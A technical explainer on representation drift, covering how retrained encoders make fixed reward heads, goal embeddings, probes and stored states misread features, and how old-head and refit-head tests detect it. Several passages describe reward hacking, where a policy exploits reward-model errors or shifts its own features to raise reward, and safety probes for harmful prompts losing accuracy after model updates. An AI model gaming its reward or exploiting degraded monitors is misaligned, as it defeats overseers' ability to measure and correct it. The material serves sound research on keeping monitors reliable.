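# Representation drift: keeping reward heads and goal embeddings valid as learned features change

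## What it means for an objective to rest on learned features

Representation drift is the change in the internal vectors a neural network produces for the same input as further training alters its weights. The name comes from neuroscience. Braun, Grant and Saxe describe in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) how the neural activity evoked by a familiar stimulus changes over time, across species and brain regions, even where perception and behaviour stay stable. In machine learning, drift matters whenever another component uses those vectors to measure success. Even if that component stays fixed, the system can end up pursuing a different outcome because the same numbers now represent something else.

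*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an early version of this problem under the name "ontological crisis". Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent's classical model of physics is replaced with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer pick out any states. With learned features, the failure is harder to notice because a changed vector still has the right number of entries, so the old formula returns a number without an error.

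### Encoders, reward heads and goal embeddings

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input (an image, a text, the state of a game) into a vector of numbers. These numbers are the input's features, and many papers call the vector a latent. We write φ for the encoder and φ(x) for the features of input x. Training determines what the numbers represent, and further training can change what they represent.

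In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number that scores an outcome. A reward head is a small function that computes this number from the features. Often it is linear:

r(x) = w · φ(x)

The head multiplies each feature by a weight from the vector w and adds up the results. Many heads also add a constant, the bias. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter language models. The simpler one's head consists of 4,096 weights and a bias. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes building such a model by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a single linear layer, then training on pairs of responses until the preferred one scores higher.

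Probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal features to detect one property, can also supply the reward directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for retracting or correcting false claims, using probes to determine whether it had done so. The resulting model, run together with the probes, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. A linear probe can perform about as well as a small neural network. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.834 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, while small neural networks scored 0.834 and 0.840.

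The other common way to state an objective in features is to store an example of success. A goal embedding is the feature vector of a desired outcome, g = φ(goal state), and the reward is closeness to it:

r(x) = −‖φ(x) − g‖

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this form and also a binary version, in which the reward is 1 when the distance falls below a threshold ε and 0 otherwise. Learned features are useful here because raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) points out that two nearly identical arrangements of objects can differ in almost every pixel. The robot planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) still uses this method. It encodes a goal image as 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each,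 predicts the results of many action sequences, and in its basic form scores each result by its mean squared distance to those numbers.

### Only the pair fixes the objective

An example with two features shows what can go wrong. Suppose the encoder maps an upright cup to (1, 0) and a spilled cup to (0, 1), and the reward head has weights w = (2, 1). The head assigns a reward of 2 to the upright cup and 1 to the spilled cup, so a system that maximises this reward keeps the cup upright.

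Now suppose more training replaces φ with a new encoder φ′ while the head stays as it was. The reward for input x changes by

w · (φ′(x) − φ(x))

and everything depends on the direction of the movement relative to w. Turn both feature vectors 30° anticlockwise and the rewards become 2.23 and −0.13. The upright cup still wins, by a wider margin. Turn them 30° clockwise and the rewards are 1.23 and 1.87, so the system now does better by spilling. With these numbers the order flips once a clockwise turn passes about 18°, while an anticlockwise turn can go past 160° before it does any harm. The size of a rotation is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which fits the finding of Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, that turns of 17° to 35° in real models barely changed how well an old probe ranked prompts.

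A change in the head can cancel a change in the encoder exactly. If φ′ = Aφ for some invertible matrix A, then the head w′ = A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, times w) gives

w′ · φ′(x) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ(x) = w · φ(x)

for every input. Swap the two axes, for instance, and the old head pays 1 for the upright cup and 2 for the spilled one; the head (1, 2) restores the original rewards. The table collects these cases and some others.

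| Change to the features | Upright cup | Spilled cup | Rewards under w = (2, 1) | Head that restores 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | (2, 1) |
| 30° anticlockwise | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 2.23 and −0.13 | (1.23, 1.87) |
| 30° clockwise | (0.87, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.23 and 1.87 | (2.23, −0.13) |
| Axes swapped | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | (1, 2) |
| All features halved | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1 and 0.5 | (4, 2) |
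| (1, 1) added to both | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 and 4 | (2, 1) with bias −3 |
| Both sent to one point | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 1.5 | None |

So neither w nor φ alone determines the system's objective. The same freedom exists in any network with two consecutive linear layers. Braun and colleagues let the weights of a two-layer linear network drift among settings that all produce the same outputs. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden features at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's function had not changed. Training can adjust a network's later layers to every change in its features, but it does not adjust a reward head or probe attached from outside. Tests of the network's ordinary behaviour would not reveal the resulting errors.

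Conversely, matching outputs can limit how much the features differ. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that if two models give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map relates their final features, and the inverse transpose of that map relates their heads. (A bias in the head absorbs any constant shift.) The theorem requires at least as many independent outputs as features. A language model that scores tens of thousands of possible next words can meet that condition, but a single reward head meets it only if there is just one feature. With more features, they can change in any direction perpendicular to w without changing the reward.

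*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) shows that if a nonlinear head's output can change by at most L per unit of movement in the features, then drift of size d changes the reward by at most L·d. This bound is reassuring when d is tiny. For larger d, it limits the change in reward but doesn't tell us whether the preference order stays the same. In the table, the two 30° turns move each cup's features by the same distance, but only one of them reverses the preference.

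### The same swap with a stored goal

The stored goal embedding, g = (1, 0), represents an upright cup, and the reward is the negative distance to g. The upright cup earns 0, the highest reward available, and the spilled cup earns −1.41. After the axes swap, the encoder maps the spilled cup to (1, 0). Because g has not changed, the spilled cup now earns 0 and the upright cup earns −1.41.

The fix is to keep the picture of the upright cup and encode it again with the new encoder, which gives g = (0, 1) and restores the original rewards. Some systems already keep the goal as an image. *GoalLadder* (2025) stores its current goal this way and periodically updates the reward function during training. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), whose encoder changes while the robot acts, gives its planner the goal image as input.

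Re-encoding the goal is a weaker repair than correcting the head, however, because it relies on distances. Rotations, reflections and constant shifts preserve distances, but stretching and skewing change them. For example, a bare table encoded as (0, 0) lies at distance 1 from the goal, closer than the spilled cup. Suppose a new encoder leaves the upright cup and the bare table where they are but moves the spilled cup to (0.8, 0.6). A linear head with w = (2, −1) still gives the upright cup, the spilled cup and the bare table their old rewards of 2, 1 and 0. But the spilled cup is now only 0.63 from the re-encoded goal, so the system will prefer a spill to a bare table, reversing its earlier preference. Restoring the old distances would take a matrix that weights the dimensions and changes along with the encoder. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* allows for a weighting matrix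 in its distance, though plain Euclidean distance worked better there.

### Three kinds of change

The cup shows changes of three kinds, and they call for different responses.

A change of coordinates, such as a rotation, swap or skew, rearranges the features' information without losing any of it. The old head may then reverse the order of outcomes, but a different head can restore the original order.

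Changing the scale or offset of the features changes the rewards but not their order. Halving every feature halves both rewards, and adding (1, 1) raises both by 3. This doesn't affect a system that only picks the better outcome, but it can affect one that uses a threshold. If a robot stops work once the reward exceeds 1.5, it never stops with the halved features, and with the shifted ones it stops in front of a spilled cup. The all-or-nothing goal reward has the same weakness, even if the goal is re-encoded. If all features shrink tenfold, a spilled cup at distance 0.14 passes a threshold of 0.2. Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests and applied them, unchanged, to models that their developer had trained further from the same base. At the probes' default threshold, the share of harmless but alarming prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the successors,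 although their ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones had hardly changed. Reward models trained on preferences have this weakness from the start, because the usual training loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and two training runs can put it in different places.

No head can recover a distinction that the features have lost. If both cups encode to (0.5, 0.5), every function of the features treats them alike. A partial loss leaves the head sensitive to small errors. If the upright cup is at (0.5, 0.5) and the spilled one at (0.51, 0.49), the head (−48, 52) still gives them rewards of 2 and 1, but an error of 0.01 in a single feature changes its reward by about half a point. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates this kind of change from the first in experiments on language models. When continued training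 had made old probes unreliable, a linear map plus a constant shift restored their performance in all nine cases, and rotation alone recovered about half of what they had lost. According to the paper, realignment only corrects how a probe reads the features and cannot restore content the model no longer stores.

### When two versions have the same objective

Comparing the numbers directly is a bad test because they can change harmlessly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this with two simple cases. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant moves it far from the original but leaves its rankings unchanged. If the reward function is instead scaled down almost to zero, flipping its sign barely moves it but reverses its rankings.

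A more useful working test uses a reference set, a fixed collection of raw inputs with labels or rankings. Two versions of an encoder and head count as having the same objective if they rank the outcomes in the set in the same order. The test uses rankings because choosing means comparing options. For example, the planner that simulates action sequences carries out the first step of the highest-scoring sequence, so doubling every score would not change its choice.

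The test covers only the inputs in the reference set. The 30° anticlockwise turn passes when the set contains just the two cups. It fails when the set also includes the bare table, whose reward is 0 before and after the turn, because the spilled cup's reward drops from 1 to −0.13 and the cup now ranks below the table.

The old objective also cannot rank cases that the old features did not distinguish. Suppose the first encoder mapped every upright cup to (1, 0), whether it held water or bleach, and a better encoder moves only the bleach cup to (1, 0.5). The old head then gives bleach a reward of 2.5 and water a reward of 2, although nobody chose that preference. Comparing these rewards with the old ones cannot show whether the preference is right, because the old rewards were tied. Somebody has to add the case to the reference set and rank it.

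Two reward functions can rank outcomes the same way but rank policies differently, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard, treating two reward functions as equivalent when they put all policies in the same order. Under uncertainty, the margins between rewards matter as well. If an upright cup is worth 2, a spilled cup 1 and a bare table 0, then an action that certainly spills the cup is worth more than a gamble with a 0.4 chance of an upright cup and a bare table otherwise, which is worth 0.8. If the features rotate 10° anticlockwise, the three outcomes keep their order, at 2.14, 0.64 and 0, but the gamble is now worth 0.86, more than the spill. Even a constant added to every reward can matter in a task that the agent can end early, because it changes what each extra step is worth. Matching rankings on the reference set is therefore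 a minimum requirement, and a system that plans under risk needs its margins checked too.

### Drift, shifted inputs and exploited rewards

A shift in inputs can look like drift. Drift changes the reward for the same input, whereas an input shift leaves the encoder and head unchanged but gives them different inputs, such as a photograph of the cup taken in dim light with a camera that wasn't used for the training images. Tsatsos reports that, with both model and probe fixed, a threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

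The third problem is that when a fixed reward contains errors, the policy can learn to exploit them. A robot might learn that a photograph of an upright cup, propped on the table, scores as well as a real one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, where the model may be inaccurate even if it predicts well on that data. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an example in language models trained with a reward based on written grading criteria. In a medical task, the reward and an independent measure of quality rose together until about step 240. Quality then peaked at 31.2% and fell, while the reward kept climbing to 72%.

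Scoring the same saved inputs with the old and new versions helps distinguish drift from other problems. If the rewards differ, the encoder or the head has changed. If they agree and the system still behaves badly, the fault lies in the inputs, in the policy's exploitation of the reward, or in an objective that was poor from the start. Distance to a goal is often a poor objective. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) shows that closeness can be the wrong measure of progress even when no encoder has drifted. It replaced the learned model with an exact simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects to the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty, with plans only five steps long.

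The check works less well when the head reads the features of the same network that is learning from the reward. Each policy update then also changes φ, and training can raise the reward by pushing the features along w without improving the outcome, so drift and exploitation become one process. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by running the original model on the student's text and computing the reward from the original model's features instead of the student's.

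## What goes stale when the encoder changes, and why it changes

Several parts of an agent depend on one version of its encoder, not only reward heads and goal embeddings. The table lists seven common ones. A replay buffer stores past experience on which an agent keeps training. A recurrent state is the vector that a network with memory uses to carry information from one time step to the next.

| Item | What the system stores | What reads it | How staleness shows |
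|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Weights that suit one encoder's features | The reward calculation | Saved inputs get different rewards, and some pairs swap places |
| Goal embedding | The feature vector of a desired outcome | The distance reward, and often the policy | The goal's own picture no longer earns the top reward |
| Subgoals in a replay buffer | Goal vectors of many different ages, each attached to a past step | The training of the policy and its value estimates | The same goal picture has different vectors in different entries |
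| Recurrent states | The memory vector at some point in an episode | The network, when training resumes from that point | Predictions differ from those after a rerun of the whole episode |
| Novelty counts | The number of visits to each cell of feature space | The exploration bonus | Familiar places earn the bonus again |
| Nearest-neighbour memory | Old feature vectors, each with a result attached | A search for the entries closest to the current input | A saved input no longer retrieves its own entry |
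| Success threshold | A distance or a score | The test that ends an episode or pays a reward | The success rate jumps at an encoder update while behaviour stays the same |

An engineer who has kept the raw inputs can recompute most of these. Novelty counts are harder to rebuild, because that takes every observation the agent has counted. They also matter a lot in some agents, where novelty is the whole objective. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fruit fly trained with no outside reward. Its encoders merge vision, smell and body position into one set of features, which both the policy and the reward module use. Some of the 20 reward schemes tested reward novelty relative to the features seen so far, so a change in the encoder would change what counts as new.

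Thresholds and similar constants are easy to overlook. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) describes agents that learn from pictures to reach any point in a maze. An agent earns an all-or-nothing reward for coming within a distance δ of the goal in feature space. Some versions also estimate how common each region of feature space is, smoothing over a fixed width of 0.1, and others train a small network to predict whether the agent will reach a given goal. The density estimate and the predictor are refit regularly, but δ and the smoothing width stay fixed, so neither constant suits the features once their scale changes. The refits also lag behind the encoder. The predictor, for example, learns from the last 500 episodes of up to 50 steps each, and the encoder may retrain two or three times during those episodes.

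### Four causes of drift

Continued training changes the features even when the data stay the same, because every update changes the weights. This can happen within a single batch. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, collects a batch of experience, splits it into minibatches and trains on them in turn, usually for several passes. According to *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), the rest of the batch, including its recurrent states, is already somewhat stale after the first minibatch update. The implementation it describes can recompute those states before each new pass.

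The encoder also changes because it is retrained on new data, often deliberately. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* explains that as a robot's policy improves, the robot reaches scenes that the encoder never saw in training, and the encoder gives these scenes arbitrary features. Retraining improves the features of new scenes, but it can also change the features of familiar ones, because the same weights produce both. Castanet and colleagues consider the change in the encoder's inputs essential, because an agent that never sees anything new isn't exploring. They attribute the harm to the change in what the features represent, and they make that change more gradual by giving the policy a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

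Fine-tuning on another task moves the features in directions that help the new task, and the old reward changes to the extent that those directions overlap with its own. The simplest case is a linear encoder, φ(x) = Wx, that somebody trains on a new task with a new head v and squared error. One gradient step of size η, on an example x with prediction error e, changes the old reward for any input x′ by

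−η e (w · v)(x · x′)

The change is zero if the two heads are perpendicular or the two inputs don't overlap. With the cup head w = (2, 1), training on a colour-recognition task whose head is (1, −2) would leave every reward unchanged, but a head of (1, 0) would change some of them. In a deep network, the overlap is harder to calculate because there are many layers between input and features, and people don't normally make the heads perpendicular.

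The last cause is pressure from the objective itself, when the training signal that comes from the reward also reaches the encoder.

### Fitting a reward and maximising it

Two quite different gradients can flow from a reward head into an encoder. One fits the head's output to a label y, by reducing ½(w · φ(x) − y)². The other simply raises the output, w · φ(x). If the features could move freely, one step of each would change them by

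fitting: −η (w · φ(x) − y) w

maximising: +η w

The fitting step and the maximising step both move the features along w. The fitting step shrinks to zero as the predicted reward approaches the label, but the maximising step doesn't depend on a label, so it never shrinks.

The spilled cup has features (0, 1), a reward of 1 and a label of 1, so a fitting step leaves its features unchanged. A maximising step with η = 0.1 moves them to (0.2, 1.1), where the reward is 1.5, and another moves them to (0.4, 1.2), where the reward is 2. Although it is still on its side, the cup now scores as well as the upright cup did at the start. A fitting step after the first maximising step would have moved the features back to (0.1, 1.05) and lowered the reward to 1.25, closer to the label. Maximising is also a problem with a stored goal, because an encoder trained to maximise −‖φ(x) − g‖ can do so by mapping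 every input to g.

An agent is supposed to raise its reward by choosing actions that lead to different inputs. When a policy shares an encoder with the function that scores it, or trains on a probe of its own features, gradient updates can also raise the reward by changing how the encoder represents those inputs.

Liu, Gu and Liu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with World Model*, trained an agent whose recurrent network serves three heads. A model head predicts the next state. A value head estimates each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after taking that action. It learns by fitting the observed reward plus a later estimate. A policy head picks actions with high Q-values. Liu and colleagues let the model and value losses train the shared network but blocked the policy head's gradient, to avoid a positive feedback loop between the policy and the value estimates.

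Fitting is safe only to the extent that its target comes from outside the encoder, as labelled rewards do. But in Liu and colleagues' formula for the model loss, the target is the next state in the learned representation, which a network could predict perfectly by making all its states alike. Their value loss includes a real reward in its target, so the shared network also has to fit something external.

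### R2D2 and stale recurrent states

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) uses the term "representational drift" and introduces an agent called R2D2. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner, which trains on it later. Because the agent's network is recurrent, the learner needs a recurrent state to start from the middle of an episode. It could use the state that the playing copy had at that moment, but older weights produced that state, and it may represent something different under the learner's current weights.

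To see how much this mattered, Kapturowski and colleagues looked at its effect on the agent's Q-values:

ΔQ = ‖q(ĥ) − q(h)‖ / |max q(ĥ)|

Here h is the stored state at some point in a replayed sequence, and ĥ is the state the current network reaches at the same point by processing the sequence. The current network turns each state into a vector of Q-values, q, and the denominator is the largest Q-value in the sequence. The measure ignores changes in the state that don't affect the Q-values, which makes it more informative than a distance between h and ĥ. It is still only a proxy, because it treats q(ĥ) as the current value, and q(ĥ) depends on how the sequence began and can differ from what the network would compute after seeing the whole episode.

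Kapturowski and colleagues compared several ways to set the network's starting state. Starting from zeros is simple, but it puts the network in a state it rarely encounters in play. Replaying whole episodes avoids this problem but makes the training sequences long and highly correlated. The remaining options are to start from the stored state or to add a "burn-in", in which the network runs through the first part of the sequence without learning from it, to reach a reasonable state. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, stored states reduced the Q-value discrepancy much more effectively than zeros did. Burn-in helped by keeping wildly inaccurate early outputs from damaging the weights. R2D2, which combines stored states with burn-in, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games and was the first agent to beat human-level scores on 52 of them.

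Burn-in works because each new observation passes through the current weights and gradually replaces the stale content. It cannot refresh information from before the burn-in began, because that information exists only in the stored state.

R2D2 also requires a lot of computation. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) counts 15,360 passes through the image encoder for each R2D2 training batch, a third of them for burn-in, compared with 512 for its alternative, RISE. RISE stores the output of a pretrained image network for each frame, and because that network is fixed, the stored outputs never go stale. At every update, it runs the recurrent layer over the last 160 of these outputs, so the recurrent state is always computed with the current weights. A second, trainable encoder processes only the current frame. Adding RISE to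 a strong Atari agent raised its score by 35.6%.

Clark and colleagues also tried storing features from the agent's own encoder, which changes throughout training. They expected staleness to hurt, but the effect was only slightly negative. Using a slowly changing average of the encoder should have made the stored features less stale, but it was detrimental too. In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), refreshing stored recurrent states with gradients similarly made little difference compared with leaving them stale. The agent in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) still avoids the risk by rebuilding its state from raw records with its current weights. Theory offers little guidance. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2023) proves that recurrent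 Q-learning converges, but it assumes a fixed rule for turning the agent's history into a state, which excludes drift.

The mild effects are encouraging for recurrent agents, but they don't carry over to a fixed reward head. In these experiments, the part of the network that reads the stale vectors is still being trained, so it can learn to handle a mixture of old and new ones.

### Imagined goals in a moving feature space

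RIG, the system in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, let the encoder change while both the goals and the rewards depended on it. The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder. It learns to compress an image into a short vector, and the other half, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the image from that vector. Training also pulls the vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, which discourages large changes in their overall scale. But it does not penalize swapping two coordinates or flipping a sign if the decoder adjusts.

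RIG first collects images with a random policy, 10,000 of them for most tasks, and trains the autoencoder on them. It then draws a random vector from the distribution of encoded images as a goal for the robot to reach. The replay buffer stores the raw observations, the action and the goal vector. When the agent trains on a stored step, it encodes the observations again and recomputes the reward as the negative distance to the goal. Half the time it also replaces the stored goal with a newly drawn one. Every few episodes, the autoencoder trains further on old and new images.

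So the observations and rewards change with the encoder, while the recorded goals stay in the coordinates of the encoder in use when they were recorded. Some of those goals are encodings of frames that the robot reached later in the same episode, and the agent could encode these frames again. An imagined goal has no original image, so to preserve its meaning RIG would have to decode the vector into an image immediately and store that image.

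RIG can tolerate drift in its stored goals because it uses them only for practice. If a vector that once stood for "puck on the left" now stands for "puck in the middle", the agent is rewarded for reaching the middle and still learns how to get there. When a user asks for a particular outcome, RIG encodes the user's picture with the current encoder. A system that relies on one carefully chosen stored goal has no such protection. Drift also harms hierarchical agents such as HESS, in which one policy sets subgoals for another in a learned feature space.

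One RIG experiment started with an untrained autoencoder and trained it after every 3,000 steps on all the images collected so far. The policy did substantially better than one whose autoencoder stayed untrained. A policy can therefore learn while its encoder changes, but the experiment did not measure how much the stale goals hurt performance, because no version of the agent re-encoded them.

Retraining the encoder also makes learning curves harder to interpret. On a real robot, RIG had no access to the puck's true position during training, so its curve for the pushing task shows rewards computed from distances in feature space. If the encoder changes during training, the curve reflects both the robot's progress and changes in how distance is measured. For the final comparison, the researchers measured the puck's distance from its target by hand over 15 attempts. The average was 4.5 cm for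 RIG and 14.9 cm for a method that compared pixels.

Another weakness of RIG was that it drew its goals from a model of the places it had already visited, so it mostly practised reaching familiar ones. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrected this by giving rare states more weight whenever the model retrains. Each visited state s gets the weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the current model's estimate of how common the state is and α is negative. Suppose the agent has spent 90% of its time in one half of a room and 10% in the other, and q reflects this accurately. With α = −1 the two halves get equal shares of the training data, and with α = −0.5 they get 75% and 25%. The retrained model then generates more goals in the less-visited half, the agent goes there more often, and the cycle repeats. A real robot using this method learned to open a door in about five hours without a hand-designed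 reward.

Skew-Fit therefore changes the encoder's training data on purpose in every round. Pong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the goals end up spread evenly over all the states the agent can reach. The theorem covers only which states serve as goals, so their feature vectors could keep changing even after the goals are evenly spread.

### How far the features moved

Castanet and colleagues measured this movement in RIG, Skew-Fit and their own method, DRAG. DRAG also emphasises neglected states, but it uses a neural network to set the weights, so that similar images get similar weights and the emphasis changes more smoothly. The measure is the average distance that the features of a fixed set of images move in one round of autoencoder training:

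d_t = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖μ_t(xᵢ) − μ_{t−1}(xᵢ)‖

Here μ_t(xᵢ) is the centre of the distribution that the encoder assigns to image xᵢ after update t. The n images come evenly from the whole maze, including parts the agent has never visited. Choosing them requires knowledge of the maze that the agent lacks, so Castanet and colleagues used the measure only for evaluation. They tracked it in four mazes over 4 million steps, with six runs of each method per maze.

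DRAG's features moved more than those of the other methods, and by similar amounts from run to run. The movement of Skew-Fit's features varied widely between runs. RIG's features almost stopped moving after a while.

RIG's encoder was the most stable by these numbers, but it had stopped changing because the agent was stuck. In the maze that Castanet and colleagues illustrate, RIG never got past the first U-turn, so its autoencoder received no new kinds of image and had little left to learn. Even with the best of four added rules for choosing goals, RIG reached fewer than 60% of the test goals on average, while DRAG reached 80% without any such rule.

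The measure also covers only one update at a time. The age of a stored goal matters because many small movements in the same direction can carry the features far from where they were when the agent stored it, while movements back and forth may cancel out. As with the cup, the distance alone doesn't show whether any two outcomes have changed places. A low d_t is reassuring only alongside evidence that the agent is still learning, such as the share of test goals it reaches, measured in the maze's true coordinates.

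## Measuring whether the objective has moved

It takes two tests on saved inputs to find out what a change in the features does to the reward, because a distance such as the one Castanet and colleagues tracked doesn't show this. One test uses the old head, and the other trains a new one, which helps distinguish features that have only moved from features that have lost information.

### The old-head and refit-head tests

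The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the reference set of labelled or ranked inputs into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Encode every input with the old encoder φ and the new encoder φ′, using the same layer and preparing the inputs in the same way.
3. For the old-head test, apply the old head h, unchanged, to the new features of the test part. Compare the result with what h achieved on the old features.
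4. For the refit-head test, train a fresh head on the new features of the fitting part, then score it on the test part.

With a ranked reference set, the score can be the share of pairs that the head puts in the right order. When there are only two classes, this share is the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines the result of the old-head test as

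ΔAUC = AUC(h ∘ φ′) − AUC(h ∘ φ)

where h ∘ φ means the head applied to the encoder's output, and both terms use the same held-out inputs. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure. Heads that started below 0.75 did not count, because they had too little to lose.

"Unchanged" must apply to everything between the features and the reward. Many probes first rescale each feature by its mean and standard deviation, and recomputing these values for the new encoder would already be a repair, so Tsatsos carried over the old values along with the probe's weights. Changes in input preparation can also spoil the comparison. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), three model updates also changed the text wrapped around each prompt, and Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of the wrapping from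 that of the new model weights.

The refit head needs separate test inputs because a head with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labelled examples perfectly even if the features are useless. Near-duplicates across the training and test inputs also make useless features look useful. Tsatsos used XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and its counterpart about killing a person. Each test held out whole types of prompt together with their counterparts.

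A refit head can also do badly because the reference set is smaller than the data that trained the old head. Training another fresh head on the old features, using the same fitting part of the reference set, shows how much of the gap comes from the smaller dataset.

For a goal embedding, the old-head test measures closeness to the stored vector. The equivalent of refitting the head is to re-encode the goal image and measure closeness to the new vector.

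### Reading the two results together

| Old head on new features | Refit head | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The old head still suits the features | None |
| Bad | Good | The coordinates moved | Repair the head or translate the features |
| Bad | Bad | The features lost the information | Change the encoder |
| Good | Much better | The old head leaves new information unused | Consider a new head, after checking what it rewards |

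Duan's experiments suggest that moved coordinates are the usual problem after fine-tuning. They include 2,520 comparisons across two language models, four kinds of probe, six depths and up to twelve updates. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, caused a big drop in 1.9% of its 840 comparisons and no failures. Fine-tuning caused big drops in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, and failures in about 14%. Duan trained fresh probes in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that unchanged probes became unreliable after the models learned to refuse harmful requests, but that quantization alone did no comparable damage.

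A good result for one head is weak evidence that another head on the same encoder still works. Under the same updates, Duan's probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of comparisons, while the probes trained on XSTest had them in only 8%. Results don't carry over between models either. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents meant to change their beliefs, then tested how well probes from the original models separated real things from fictional ones. Training Qwen3-14B directly on the documents lowered the probes' AUC from 0.84 to 0.65. Training an earlier version of the model on them and adding the resulting weight change to the finished one lowered it only to 0.75. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same two methods lowered it from 0.84 to 0.82 and 0.83, respectively.

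If both results are bad, the features may still contain the information, and the refit head may be too simple to extract it. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a partly trained language model would answer a question correctly. A linear probe had an average AUC of 0.58, not much better than guessing. A small transformer that used features from every layer of the same model reached 0.79. However, a system whose reward head must be linear can't use information that only a transformer can extract.

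The transformer probes also stayed useful as training continued. On one model, Apertus-8B, a probe trained at 400,000 steps had an AUC of 0.74 on the final version, at 2.6 million steps, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that version. The old probe therefore kept most of the accuracy of a new one. This is encouraging for flexible heads that draw on many layers, but it isn't evidence about linear heads, which had little accuracy to lose on this task.

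In one of Tsatsos's results, an old probe scored higher on the new model but still missed usable information. On OR-Bench, a second collection of prompts, a probe trained on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.70 on that model and 0.76 on its instruction-tuned successor. Testing only the old probe would have shown an improvement and given no reason to act, but a probe trained on the successor scored 0.82. But fresh probes don't always score higher than old ones. On the instruction-tuned successor of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe scored 0.76 on OR-Bench and the fresh one 0.74. Both were trained only on XSTest, so neither had an advantage on OR-Bench.

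### Four geometric measures and what they ignore

Geometric measures compare two encoders without using the head, and most need no labels. The simplest is mean displacement, the average distance that Castanet and colleagues tracked, which ignores the direction of movement. Even without knowing the direction, we can prove a linear head safe if the largest displacement of any input, rather than the average, is small enough. If that largest displacement is d, Chu's bound limits the change in any reward to ‖w‖d, so two outcomes cannot swap order unless their rewards were within 2‖w‖d of each other. For the cups, with w = (2, 1) and rewards one point apart, no movement below 0.22 can reverse the preference.

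The angle between class directions needs two labelled classes. A class direction u runs from the average features of one class to the average features of the other, and the angle between the old and new directions is

θ = arccos(u · u′ / (‖u‖ ‖u′‖))

The angle does not measure any shift common to both classes, the distance between them, the spread within each, or the direction of the head's weights. It also depends on the units of the features. In Tsatsos's raw data, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result, and the cosine for a single pair of models varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. Dividing both models' features by the old model's standard deviations made the cosine stable.

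Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among inputs. Let X hold the old features and Y the new ones, with a row for each input, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

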